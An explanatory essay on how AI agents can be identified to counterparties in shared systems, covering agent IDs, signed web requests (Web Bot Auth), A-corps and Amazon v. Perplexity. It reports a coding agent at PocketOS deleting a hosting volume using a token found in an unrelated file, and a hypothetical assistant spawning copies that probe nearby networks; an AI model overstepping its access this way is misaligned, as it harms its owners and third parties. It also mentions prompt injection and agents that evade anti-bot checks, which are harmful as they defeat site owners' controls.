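# How automated agents can be made visible to those who share a system with them

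## What other participants need to know about an agent

An AI agent is software, today usually built on a language model, that takes actions in a system with limited human direction. It may buy goods, edit documents, negotiate a price or change code. Many of the systems agents act in are shared with people, companies and other programs that are acting at the same time. These other participants have to decide how to treat the agent, so they need some way to tell what it is, whose it is and what it can do there.

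Suppose a dental clinic lets an agent reorder up to $500 of supplies through a supplier's portal that staff and other agents also use. A software company runs the agent on another firm's model. The agent logs in with a clinic employee's account, so the supplier's records list both her orders and the agent's under her name.

The supplier is a counterparty, meaning a person, organisation or program that deals with the agent and must decide how to treat it. The agent's identity, principal, capability, access route and power all affect that decision.

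### Five features that come apart

Identity concerns which agent this is and, more exactly, which running copy of it. The software company may run the same reordering agent for hundreds of clinics. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call each running copy an agent instance. Each instance has its own user, tools, memory and history of interactions. Two instances of one agent can behave differently, so a supplier could have good reason to block one and serve the other. The supplier can't rely on the device or connection to tell them apart, because several agents may share one device, and one agent may use several devices and connections at once (*Agentic Communication Networks*, 2026).

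"Identity" is also used loosely. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish four meanings: the trained model; the configured agent, with its instructions and tools; the workload, which is the particular process running on a particular machine at a given moment; and delegated identity, which is whatever a person or organisation has authorised the software to do for them. They warn that conflating the four leads to mismatched solutions. In the clinic's case, for example, the supplier could verify that a genuine process on the software company's server sent the order and still not know which clinic wants the gloves.

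The principal is the person or institution an agent acts for, here the clinic. The software company is the operator, and the firm that built the model is its developer. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also separates these roles, though it calls the operator the "deployer". It gives the example of Microsoft, which put OpenAI's models into its own products without having developed them. This separation is becoming more common as companies start to buy agents from specialist firms, a trend described in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. If the clinic's agent orders 400 boxes instead of four, the cause may be a careless instruction from the clinic, a bad set-up by the software company or an error by the model. The only personal name the supplier has is that of the employee,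 who is not the principal, the operator or the developer.

Capability is what an agent is able to do, given its model and tools. The clinic's agent can read a catalogue, compare prices and fill in an order form, so it can very probably fill in any other form as well. A counterparty may care about weakness as much as strength, because less capable agents could be easier targets for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the agent follows as an instruction. Reid and colleagues add that capability differs from reliability, because agents built on language models can do a task well under some conditions and fail after a small change of wording.

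An agent's access route is the way it enters a system. It might have its own account, call a programming interface (a channel built for software rather than people), or use its user's login. The clinic's arrangement is not unusual. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite from another source, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared keys to programming interfaces, and the rest let them use credentials issued to a human.

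An agent's power is what a particular system permits it to do, whether or not anyone meant to grant it. The agent uses the employee's account, so it can change the delivery address just as she can. The clinic never wanted that, the software company may not know about it, and the supplier gave the permission to a person. Conversely, the clinic set a $500 limit, but nothing in the login passes it to the portal.

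An accident in April 2026 had the same structure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, describes how a coding agent at the startup PocketOS met a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the startup's hosting provider. The agent used an access token, a string of characters that software presents in place of a password, which it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains, but Railway's tokens of that kind carried authority over everything, including the live data. The disruption lasted about 30 hours. The Daily WTF's *empty pockets* quotes the founder as writing that the company had "no idea" the token reached so far, and criticizes the company for keeping a token in its code at all. Much of the story rests on the founder's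 account.

The features also change independently. If the software company switches to a stronger model next month, the agent's capability grows while its principal, access route and power stay the same. If the clinic promotes the employee and the supplier widens her permissions, the agent's power grows without any change to the agent itself. Reid and colleagues combine tools, permissions and reachable systems into one notion, the "action space", which suits a company examining its own agent. Separate features are more useful to a supplier, because it sets the permissions in its portal but does not control the model.

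| Feature | The facts in the clinic's case | What the supplier's records hold |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One running copy of the software company's reordering agent | The employee's name |
| Principal | The clinic | The clinic, as owner of the account |
| Capability | Reading pages, comparing prices, filling in forms | Nothing |
| Access route | The employee's login, used by software | An ordinary staff login |
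| Power | Everything her account permits, including a change of address | Her permissions, with no sign that an agent has them |

### What counterparties do with the information

Participants most immediately need information about an agent to decide whether to deal with it, and on what terms. A service may refuse a request that comes without certain guarantees, for instance about the agent's security, as Chan and colleagues noted in 2024. Often it is better to change the terms. The supplier could ship gloves to the address on file without extra checks and ask a human at the clinic to confirm any new address, but only if it can tell the agent's request from the employee's. Chan and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper that counterparties would be more willing to deal with an agent tied to a legal person, because they could more easily obtain a remedy if something went wrong. They supported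 this with an analogy to ride-hailing, where checks on drivers' identities reassure passengers. The argument is plausible, but the analogy is its only support.

Participants also need to know about an agent in order to coordinate. Suppose a receptionist sees a glove order that an agent placed under her colleague's name. She asks the colleague, who knows nothing about it, and one of them places the order again. *When Bots Join the Team* (2026), a study of open-source software projects, treats a stable name as part of what makes a software agent a participant in a community, because other members can then address the agent and refer back to what it did. The study cites earlier work by Song, Agarwal and Wen, who found that invisible AI assistants made coordination in projects harder even as they raised individual output. This finding is consistent with the idea that a name helps, but it doesn't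 prove it, because an invisible assistant and a named bot differ in more than the name. The bots in the study are very simple, and it argues that if participants this simple leave traces that matter, the effect cannot depend on sophisticated reasoning.

Participants also need to know who is responsible for an agent so that they can seek redress if it harms them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes several kinds of deliberate abuse: an agent that probes a company's programming interface for weaknesses, a romance scam with hundreds of victims, and a set of fake accounts. In each case, the harmed party has a record of the interaction but no direct way to connect it to the responsible operator. The clinic's supplier is slightly worse off in one respect, because its record names the wrong person. If someone tricks the agent into sending a year's supply of anaesthetic to a stranger's address,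 the first person questioned will be an employee who was at lunch when the order was placed.

Unlike the other two uses, redress does not require the information in advance. A trusted intermediary could hold the principal's identity and release it only when needed, as internet providers can identify a subscriber in a criminal investigation. The supplier would not see the identity at the time of the order but could still recover its loss. Chan and colleagues (2025) favour keeping this option open, because an agent can be tied to a legal identity without making that identity public, and a loss of anonymity can expose people to harassment or deter whistleblowers.

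### When a feature counts as visible

Chan, Ezell and colleagues defined visibility in 2024 as "information about where, why, how, and by whom certain AI agents are used". They intended it for audiences including regulators, governments and the general public, and proposed three kinds of measure: identifiers that would mark an agent's actions, real-time monitoring that would let operators and service providers flag problems as they happen, and activity logs that would let investigators reconstruct them afterwards.

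Visibility in the 2024 sense is broader than perceptibility to the other participants. A complete log on the software company's servers adds a great deal to visibility, but the supplier's clerk learns nothing from it when looking at a request to change an address. Of the three measures, only identifiers are designed to reach the people and programs that deal with an agent directly, and the 2024 paper leaves open which of them should see the identifiers.

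In this narrower sense, a feature is visible to a participant if its signal arrives when the participant has to decide, and if the participant can understand and check that signal.

Participants need to know that an agent is involved while they can still act on that information, and a system can easily fail to tell them in time by accident. A monthly report listing which orders came from agents would help a supplier's accountants, but it would arrive too late to stop a parcel from going to the wrong address.

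Different participants understand different signals. Most programs that visit a website send a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the program. The website's software can read it, but a receptionist wondering about an order for gloves never sees it and would learn little from it if she did. When the participant is another agent, a field in a standard format may be more useful than a friendly icon beside the order.

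Checking this information is harder, because anyone can type "I am ordering for the dental clinic", and a user-agent string is just as easy to fake. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues observe that counterparties may be unable to judge claims that developers, operators and users make about their own agents. They add that a counterparty can sometimes inspect an agent's work instead, for example by running software that tests the code it has submitted. The supplier cannot test an address this way, because a wrong one looks just as valid.

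Current practice falls well short of the three tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. It found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI for 21 of them. Seven published stable user-agent strings and the ranges of internet addresses they use, so a website can check one against the other. Six used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their requests looked like ordinary human traffic. The index relied on public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation mentions. Staufer concluded, in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, that website operators can no longer tell a human visitor, a legitimate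 agent and a content-scraping bot apart. That is about right for the six, but too strong for the seven that publish their details, provided the operator checks them.

### Signatures, keys, certificates and tokens

Most proposals for making claims checkable rest on a few tools from computer security. The basic one is a pair of keys, two long numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the owner's software uses the message and the private key to compute a string called a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the message. Changing even one character of the message makes the test fail, and in practice nobody can produce a signature that passes without the private key.

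One agent in the index by Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs each request it sends to a website, and the website can check the signature against a public key that OpenAI has published. A successful check shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not whom the agent was acting for or whether that person wanted the result.

A public key is only a number, though, so the website needs some reason to believe that it belongs to OpenAI and not to an impostor. It can get that reason from a certificate, which is a statement, signed by another party, that a given key belongs to a given holder. Secure websites use certificates to show who controls a domain. Chan and colleagues suggest that certificates for agents could carry further claims, such as which tools an agent can use or how much autonomy its user has allowed it. The signature proves who made the statement and that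 nobody has changed it since, but whether the statement is true depends on how carefully the signer checked it.

A service issues an access token to a program, usually after the account's owner has approved, and the program presents it with every request. The most widely used standard for this is OAuth. A token can have an expiry date and a scope, which lists the actions it covers. If the clinic's employee had approved a token that covered only orders, the agent would not have needed her password and could not have accessed the delivery address, provided the supplier's portal enforced that scope. In the PocketOS case, Railway had not built its system to enforce such a scope. Tokens also do little to identify an agent outside the service that issued them. The supplier cannot use its own token to recognise the same agent in another shop, or to link a second agent to the one that created it.

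None of these tools closes the gap between what an agent can do and what it will do. Because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, Otsuka and colleagues stress that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave. The tools also do not pass the three tests on their own. A signature arrives with the request and a program can check it instantly, but the clerk and the receptionist need the portal to put the result into words.

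### Five positions and three questions

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what an agent should have to show. Five positions recur:

- An agent should carry an identifier that leads to an accountable party. Proposals range from a unique number for each agent instance to a new kind of legal entity, the "A-corp" of *How to Count AIs* (2026), through which the law could reward and punish the AI systems inside it.
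- An agent that acts for a user owes a website no more than the user's browser does. The AI search company Perplexity argues along these lines when it compares its assistant to a human one.
- Counterparties should see who authorised the act, by means of a signed and limited delegation from the principal.
- Counterparties need evidence of what the agent can do from someone other than the agent or its operator, or from the hardware it runs on.
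- The shared system should itself display the agents inside it, with their powers, to everyone who works there.

Systems for making agents visible differ in three ways. The first is whether a counterparty can detect a false or missing identity. This is much easier where one organisation governs every agent than where several organisations share a set of rules or no common authority exists. The second is whether agents that declare themselves are treated worse than agents that pass for human, which would put every honest operator at a disadvantage. The third is who controls the registers and entry points, and so decides which agents may enter.

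## The case for identifiers that lead to an accountable party

Many things that can cause harm already carry an identifier. An aircraft's tail number links that particular aircraft to its maintenance records and past incidents. The serial number on an appliance lets the manufacturer recall it and helps an injured owner establish who is liable. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) draws on such examples to propose identifiers for AI. The ID would refer to the agent instance and not only to the product, because an attacker may have hijacked one copy while another works as intended.

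The identifiers that services already use are inadequate for tracing an agent across services to its operator. A token works only at the service that issued it, and a user account cannot distinguish between two agents working for the same user. For example, if an agent that makes recommendations for its owner malfunctions and spams discussion forums, each forum can cancel its access, but the agent can then move to the next one. If the agent carried the same ID everywhere, the forums could report that ID to its operator. An operator that responds to complaints could investigate after receiving several about the same ID, and shut the agent down.

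Chan and colleagues also imagine a fraudster who tells an agent to run scam phone calls. The agent creates sub-agents, perhaps with several operators, and each sub-agent makes calls through a telephone company. If each sub-agent has to present an ID, the company can store it with the call record. When a victim complains, the police can follow a link from the sub-agent's ID to the ID of the agent that created it, and from there to the fraudster. The police could instead trace internet addresses through the access providers, and Chan and colleagues concede that the IDs might only save time. The fraudster could also pick an operator that issues no IDs, unless the telephone company refuses to connect agents without one.

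*How to Count AIs*, an article by two law professors and a philosopher, gives a reason why identification is unlikely to appear by itself. It describes a hypothetical household in 2030 whose assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another firm's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents to probe nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. Perhaps nobody in the chain meant any harm. But everyone who builds or uses agents runs some risk of liability, so each of them would prefer, other things being equal, that their agents were hard to trace. Hiding also takes little effort, because starting another copy of an agent is much easier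 than stealing a person's identity.

The story is invented, but the incentive it describes is ordinary, and is the best argument for having someone insist on identifiers. Chan and colleagues think that governments and large companies could require them, and that services could slow down agents that present no ID. They point to secure web connections, which became the norm without central enforcement after browsers, search engines and other organisations pushed for them.

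### What an ID would contain

An ID in this proposal has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance. In the simplest version, it combines a piece shared by every copy of the system with a piece unique to one copy. The clinic's agent might have the identifier "reorder3:88412", where "reorder3" stands for the software company's product and "88412" for the clinic's copy. If the company switches to a different model, the first piece should change too.

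An attribute is any information about the instance that the ID contains or links to. It could concern the agent's behaviour (such as past incidents), its properties (such as test results), its instructions, or its relationship to other agents. As a start, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest including a description of the system, a database of incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

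The level of detail matters in incident records. From a list for the whole product, the supplier would learn whether this kind of agent tends to order 400 boxes instead of four. A list for the clinic's own copy could show that it has been misbehaving since last week, perhaps because someone has hijacked it. A list for the clinic itself could show that this customer gives careless instructions, but it begins to resemble a credit file. Chan and colleagues worry that services might use such information to rank people and unfairly turn some away.

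Linking instances requires rules about what counts as a new one. Under the suggested rules, a new conversation gets a new ID, a saved conversation keeps its ID when the user reopens it, and an instance that combines several others gets a new ID with links to its parts. An operator can apply these rules only to what it can see. If a user copies one conversation into a new one by hand, no link will connect them. If a user writes a program that combines two hosted agents, neither operator will know that a third agent exists. The same problem arises when agents start other agents, and Chan and colleagues noted in *Visibility into AI Agents* that nobody had a method for determining when this had happened.

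That earlier paper also considers which of an agent's outputs should carry the identifier. The output's format affects how to attach it. An image can carry a watermark, a hidden pattern that a determined user may be able to remove, and a request to a programming interface can carry an extra line of text. Whether the identifier is worth attaching depends on the output's content. Any purchase may warrant one, while a request for computing power might need one only above a certain amount. The clinic's agent might sensibly put the identifier on every order and every change of address, but not on every catalogue page it reads.

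The next decision is who sees the identifier. When an agent makes a payment, the bank, the seller and the firm that provides the bank's programming interface could all be allowed to see it. So could other agents, which may need to know what they are dealing with. An identifier could also reveal only that some agent was involved. That would be enough for a receptionist deciding whether to ask a colleague about an order, but not for an investigator trying to find the responsible company.

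Selective disclosure lets the software company show each recipient only some of the agent's attributes. The company could confirm to the supplier that the agent's instructions contain no attempt to override its safeguards, without showing the instructions, which may include private details about the clinic. It could disclose the user's name only to the authorities. However, it can do little to stop recipients from passing on what they learn.

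### When a counterparty can trust an ID

In *IDs for AI Systems*, four conditions have to hold before a counterparty can trust that an ID gives accurate information about the agent in front of it:

1. The ID that arrives is the same as the one its issuer created.
2. The issuer named on the ID really did create it.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that presents it.
4. The counterparty trusts the issuer.

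Attackers can undermine the first three, and each attack has a known defence. The examples below apply them to the clinic's supplier.

| Attack | What would happen at the supplier's portal | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Someone alters the ID on its way to the portal, for example by deleting a past incident | An encrypted connection that exposes any change in transit |
| ID spoofing | A stranger writes an ID and puts the software company's name on it | A digital signature by the company, with a third party vouching for its key |
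| Instance spoofing | A stranger copies the genuine ID of the clinic's agent and attaches it to another agent | A cryptographic tie between the ID and each particular output of the agent |

A signed ID is not enough by itself to prevent instance spoofing. The copied ID is genuine and its signature is valid, so it would pass the portal's checks. The ID has to be bound to something the thief cannot reproduce. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from C2PA, a standard that attaches signed statements of origin to images and other media. If the software company signs each order together with the ID, a thief who copies the ID cannot use it to sign a different order.

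Cryptography cannot meet the fourth condition. Chan and colleagues set aside the questions of trust and of whether the attributes are accurate. An issuer can make honest mistakes, and even one that everyone trusts can let its documents become outdated. Chan and colleagues observe that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, which describes the system's abilities and risks.

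A weak ID system could also cause harm that would not occur without one. If a criminal's agent can pass for the clinic's and the police treat the ID as conclusive, the clinic has to prove its innocence and may lack the expertise to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to rely on IDs as their only evidence.

The two 2024 papers are more cautious than the position that people now build on them. *Visibility into AI Agents* says that researchers need to understand its measures and reduce their side effects before anyone implements them. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends "limited experimentation", mainly where agents could have a large impact, as when they move money or contact people. Even there, Chan and colleagues would let agents without IDs use a service, perhaps at a slower rate. They did not know what information belongs on an ID, or how to limit the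 damage when verification fails. They also feared that if agents with IDs dealt mainly with each other, everyone else would be at a disadvantage, including people who run an agent on their own computer and have no operator to issue an ID. Agents have become much more capable since then, which makes identifiers more useful but doesn't settle any of these doubts.

### Tying the identifier to a registered entity

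An identifier that leads only to a piece of software leaves the injured party with nobody to sue. *How to Count AIs* proposes to solve this with the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued under its own name.

If someone founded an A-corp, an AI system would receive a private key with full authority over it. The law would treat any act that carried the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own, and would ignore any act without them. The key holder could issue more limited tokens to other agents, letting one read certain settings and another spend up to $100. A public register would list each A-corp's owner and public keys. If the clinic's agent worked through an A-corp, the supplier's portal could check the signature on an order against the register in a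 fraction of a second.

The main advantage of this design is that the supplier would not need to know how many AI systems helped to place the order, or whether the copy that sent it still exists. Agents are hard to count because copies split, merge and disappear, but it is easy to check whose key signed an order. Software companies already check signatures at very large scale.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib use the term "thin identity" for the link between an agent's act and a responsible human, and compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. They also want "thick identity", which would pick out AI agents themselves as lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law could deter them directly. They argue that an owner may take every reasonable precaution and still be unable to foresee what an agent will do, in which case penalising the owner would prevent nothing.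 They compare this to a shop employee attacking someone, where the law may sometimes hold the employer liable, but it would be strange if it could never act against the employee.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge from incentives. The A-corp would own the money and computing power that its AI systems need to pursue their goals. The AI systems in charge would therefore delegate authority carefully, since a badly chosen subordinate could waste these assets or expose the A-corp to a lawsuit. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear, so over time the remaining ones would be those whose members work toward the same goals.

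The argument for thin identity is much stronger than the argument for thick identity. The argument for thin identity relies on company law and key checks that already work. The argument for thick identity rests on a prediction about how a market that does not exist yet would behave, supported by analogies to human firms instead of experiments. It assumes that agents will reliably protect assets to further their goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply to the charge of anthropomorphism that agents need only behave as if they had goals, and don't need to have feelings. That is a fair answer to a philosophical objection, but whether agents behave this way consistently is still an empirical question. A supplier that only wants compensation for a bad order can accept the register and the keys without answering that question.

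Thin identity also has gaps. The proposal gives owners limited liability by default, so an owner could put very little money into an A-corp and lose no more than that. Courts can already reach the personal assets of owners who underfund a company or use it to hide fraud, and Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want them to do this aggressively. Every act under the A-corp's credentials would count as its own. This helps counterparties, because the A-corp could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority, but it seems harsh for an owner whose key leaks. In the PocketOS accident, an agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file, and an A-corp that stored its key as carelessly might be liable for whatever the finder did with it.

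They expect some counterparties to ask for A-corp credentials voluntarily, but not enough of them. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to ask for credentials. An agent may present false ones. A buyer and a seller of illegal goods may both prefer anonymity, and an ordinary business may prefer not to check, since checking costs money and ignorance can be a defence. So they want the law to require agents that take significant actions to present credentials, and businesses to check them. A narrower version would cover only areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

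The credential would normally show the counterparty only the A-corp, just as a merchant sees that a card is valid while the bank knows the cardholder. This is in tension with the same article's insistence that ownership go on the public record, and the choice between the two matters a good deal for privacy.

### What user-agent strings and robots.txt can prove

No register of A-corps exists, and websites rely on much weaker signals, such as the user-agent string. Any program can fake this string, and even an operator who wants sites to recognise its agent may have a good reason to send a misleading one. Many agents work through Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google's Chrome is built, and present themselves as Chromium because some sites display properly only in browsers they recognise.

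Checking the string against an operator's published internet addresses gives better evidence, but *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why this is still confusing. An agent's operator often rents its servers from a cloud company, which owns the addresses and lists them as its own. The operator then lists the same addresses, with little to show that it is the one using them. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner.

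Site owners can also state their wishes in robots.txt, a text file that lists which automated visitors may fetch which parts of a site. The server doesn't enforce the file, so the visiting program has to read it, look for its own name and comply. The file doesn't record who visited, and a program that ignores it and gives a false name leaves a record that points to someone else.

The paper *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) cites a large 2025 study which found that scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, follow robots.txt selectively. In the index of 30 agents by Staufer and colleagues, the developers of six agents state explicitly that their crawlers respect the file. The developers of 16 do not clearly explain how their agents handle robots.txt or CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that sites use to keep software out), or how they access websites. Agents that carry out tasks for a user often ignore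 the file, and the company behind one of them, BrowserUse, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Amazon and Perplexity have gone to court over the separate question of whether rules for crawlers should bind an agent acting for one person.

### How an agent signs its requests

A signed request replaces the name that an agent gives itself with one that a site can check. The method described by Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, is known as Web Bot Auth. It works as follows:

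1. The agent's operator generates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a file at a standard location on its own domain. The file can list several keys, each with a start and an end date. The sample key in the document is valid for 30 days.
2. For each request, the agent's software assembles a short text. The text includes the domain of the site it is visiting, the operator's own domain, the time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key, which is a short string computed from the key itself. The software signs this text with the private key.
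3. The agent sends the request with three extra lines. They contain the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the operator's domain.
4. The site reads the operator's domain from the request, downloads the file over a secure connection and picks the key that matches the fingerprint. It keeps a copy, so that it can check later requests without another download.
5. The site reconstructs the text from the request it received and tests the signature against the key.

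The site then finds that the signature is valid, finds that it is invalid, or cannot decide, for instance because the operator's server is down. Meunier and Major warn sites against treating an undecided result as valid or invalid. The operator and the site need no earlier agreement, which is a great advantage over passwords and shared secrets that an agent would have to arrange with every site.

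This procedure protects well against spoofing, because a stranger can claim the software company's domain but cannot produce a signature that matches the key in the company's file. It protects less well against copied signatures, because the required parts of the signed text tie the signature to a site, not to a particular request. Anyone who obtains a signed request for a glove price could attach the same signature to an order for anaesthetic on the same portal, and it would pass until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend expiry within 24 hours, and the signature in their example lasts about three hours.

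An agent can close this gap by also signing the type of request, the page it concerns and a digest of the contents, a short string that changes whenever the contents change. The document leaves these additions optional. Most automated visitors only read pages, and a compulsory digest would make every agent compute one before sending anything. Leaving the additions optional is reasonable for a search crawler, but a portal that accepts orders should require them.

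Theft of the private key is more serious. The operator can delete the matching public key from its file, but a site will keep accepting the stolen key until it refreshes its copy of the file, which in the example could take a day.

Even a signature that nobody has stolen or copied shows only that someone who holds a key published at a certain web address signed the request. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator that has ruined its reputation can drop one domain and start again under another. The protocol serves honest operators who want sites to recognise them across visits. A site can trace a signature to an accountable party only if it knows from some other source who is behind the domain.

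A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), would let operators publish a file with more about themselves, including the agent's purpose and how many requests a site should expect. These details resemble the attributes in *IDs for AI Systems*. Operators write the file themselves, so a site still has to decide whether to believe it.

The standard for automated visitors is still a draft. It builds on a general technique for signing web requests, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains many of the internet's technical rules, published as a standard in February 2024. Slides for the IETF's 124th meeting, in late 2025, listed public implementations in five programming languages, 22 open issues and the question of whether the working group should adopt the document. The group has since adopted it and published its first version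 on 1 September 2026. That draft expires in March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. Its details are still changing. The format of the line that carries the operator's domain has already changed once, and some agents still send the old form.

Few agents have been found to sign their requests, but the evidence is limited. ChatGPT Agent was the only signer among the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, but that sample is small and the count is now most of a year old, so more agents may well sign today. Meunier and Major wrote in September 2026 that most web requests carry no signature, but those requests include ones from people using ordinary browsers, so the share of agents that sign remains unknown. They add that a site cannot tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is software or a person, or whether it is hiding something.

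If the software company behind the clinic's agent adopts the method, an order for gloves still reaches the supplier's portal under the employee's login, but with a valid signature from the company's domain. The supplier then knows that software placed the order and which company to call if something looks odd. It can apply the extra check on changes of address to the agent alone, and slow down or block the company's agents without locking out anyone at the clinic.

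The supplier cannot tell from the signature which clinic sent the agent, because all the company's agents may sign with the same key. It still has to infer the clinic from the login, which anyone with the employee's password could use. The company could give each clinic's agent its own key, but it would then have to tell the supplier which key belonged to which clinic, and the method exists largely to avoid such private arrangements.

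The supplier also cannot learn from the signature what the agent may buy. Meunier and Major leave authorisation and delegation out of the protocol. The portal still does not receive the clinic's $500 limit, so an order for $5,000 of anaesthetic would pass the check.

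## The case that a user's agent owes a site no more than a browser does

A signature lets the supplier recognise the software company's agent only if the company wants to be recognisable. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. The company declined to mark the assistant's visits to Amazon and has defended the assistant as part of the customer's own browser.

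The argument is that someone who tells an assistant to buy a kettle is the buyer, just as if she had clicked through the pages herself. She has logged in, so the shop knows whose order it is and whom to charge. Her browser may already fill in her address and card number without notifying the shop. On this view, a label identifying the assistant adds nothing the shop needs to complete the sale, but gives the shop an easy way to refuse it.

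The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), an American digital rights group, made the most careful version of the argument in a court brief it filed jointly with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organisations. They feared that if site owners could use anti-hacking law against browsing tools they disliked, the owners could forbid password managers, and screen readers for people with visual impairments. In 2020, Facebook threatened the developers of a small browser that changed how Facebook appeared to its users.

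Two of the brief's examples also show why software might have a good reason not to identify itself. Journalists at ProPublica wrote a program that posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription, and found that Amazon's ranking was hiding the best deals from many shoppers. Researchers studying Airbnb used automated browsers to send inquiries under different names. Hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. Neither test would have worked well if every request had been labeled as coming from software.

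These examples support a right to use undeclared software in some cases, but they don't establish that an agent placing orders never owes the seller notice. The brief's narrower aim was to keep a criminal statute from applying to the makers of such tools.

The worry about discrimination is well founded in Amazon's case. According to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, a note on the dispute by the law firm Cooley, Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for instance through a user-agent string, and confine them to the public parts of the site. An agent that identified itself would therefore make it easier for Amazon to keep it out of the checkout.

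### How Comet's assistant shops

Comet has three parts: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, the assistant inside that browser, and Perplexity's AI systems on the company's own servers. When a user asks for a kettle, they work together as follows:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon. If the user has logged in, it also sends a cookie, a string that Amazon issued at login so that it could recognise her.
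2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers work out the next step and send back instructions.
4. The assistant carries them out in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation stressed that only the browser exchanges data with Amazon, and that the user's password stays on her device. The assistant therefore reaches Amazon through her login on her own machine. The clinic's agent also uses a person's login but runs on the software company's server.

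### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not operate in the Amazon store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes Amazon's complaint, which alleges that a Perplexity representative falsely claimed Comet was not "agentic", that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued in November.

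The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar Californian statute. The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and it lets victims sue. It fit the case awkwardly because the customers had let the assistant into their own accounts, which raised the question of whose permission counts.

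On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant before trial if the plaintiff seems likely to win. She cited "strong evidence" that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's, and had sent private account information back to Perplexity, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company had gathered people's Facebook data with their consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to delete the customer data it had collected there.

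The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect. On appeal, Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser's autofill. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers directed the assistant through the store, so the assistant's actions were Perplexity's own. At the June hearing, the judges pushed back when Perplexity's lawyers compared prompting Comet to searching in Safari or Chrome, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026).

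Perplexity nevertheless won. On 4 August 2026, the panel vacated the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to succeed under either statute.

### What the court decided and what it left open

The ruling depends on the word "access", which the court read as entering a computer system. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the judges first found that Perplexity's machines did not communicate directly with Amazon's. They then found that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers by means of the assistant. The user had entered them, with the assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entry by Perplexity.

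The assistant itself could not be the intruder either, because the federal statute punishes "whoever" gains access, and the court took that to mean a person. The court called the assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). California's law defines access more broadly, but the court held that liability under it still depends on which person gained or caused the access.

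The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon had been illegal, customers who asked it to shop for them might have been helping to commit a crime. The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Amazon had argued, for example, that the assistant might not choose the best price or product.

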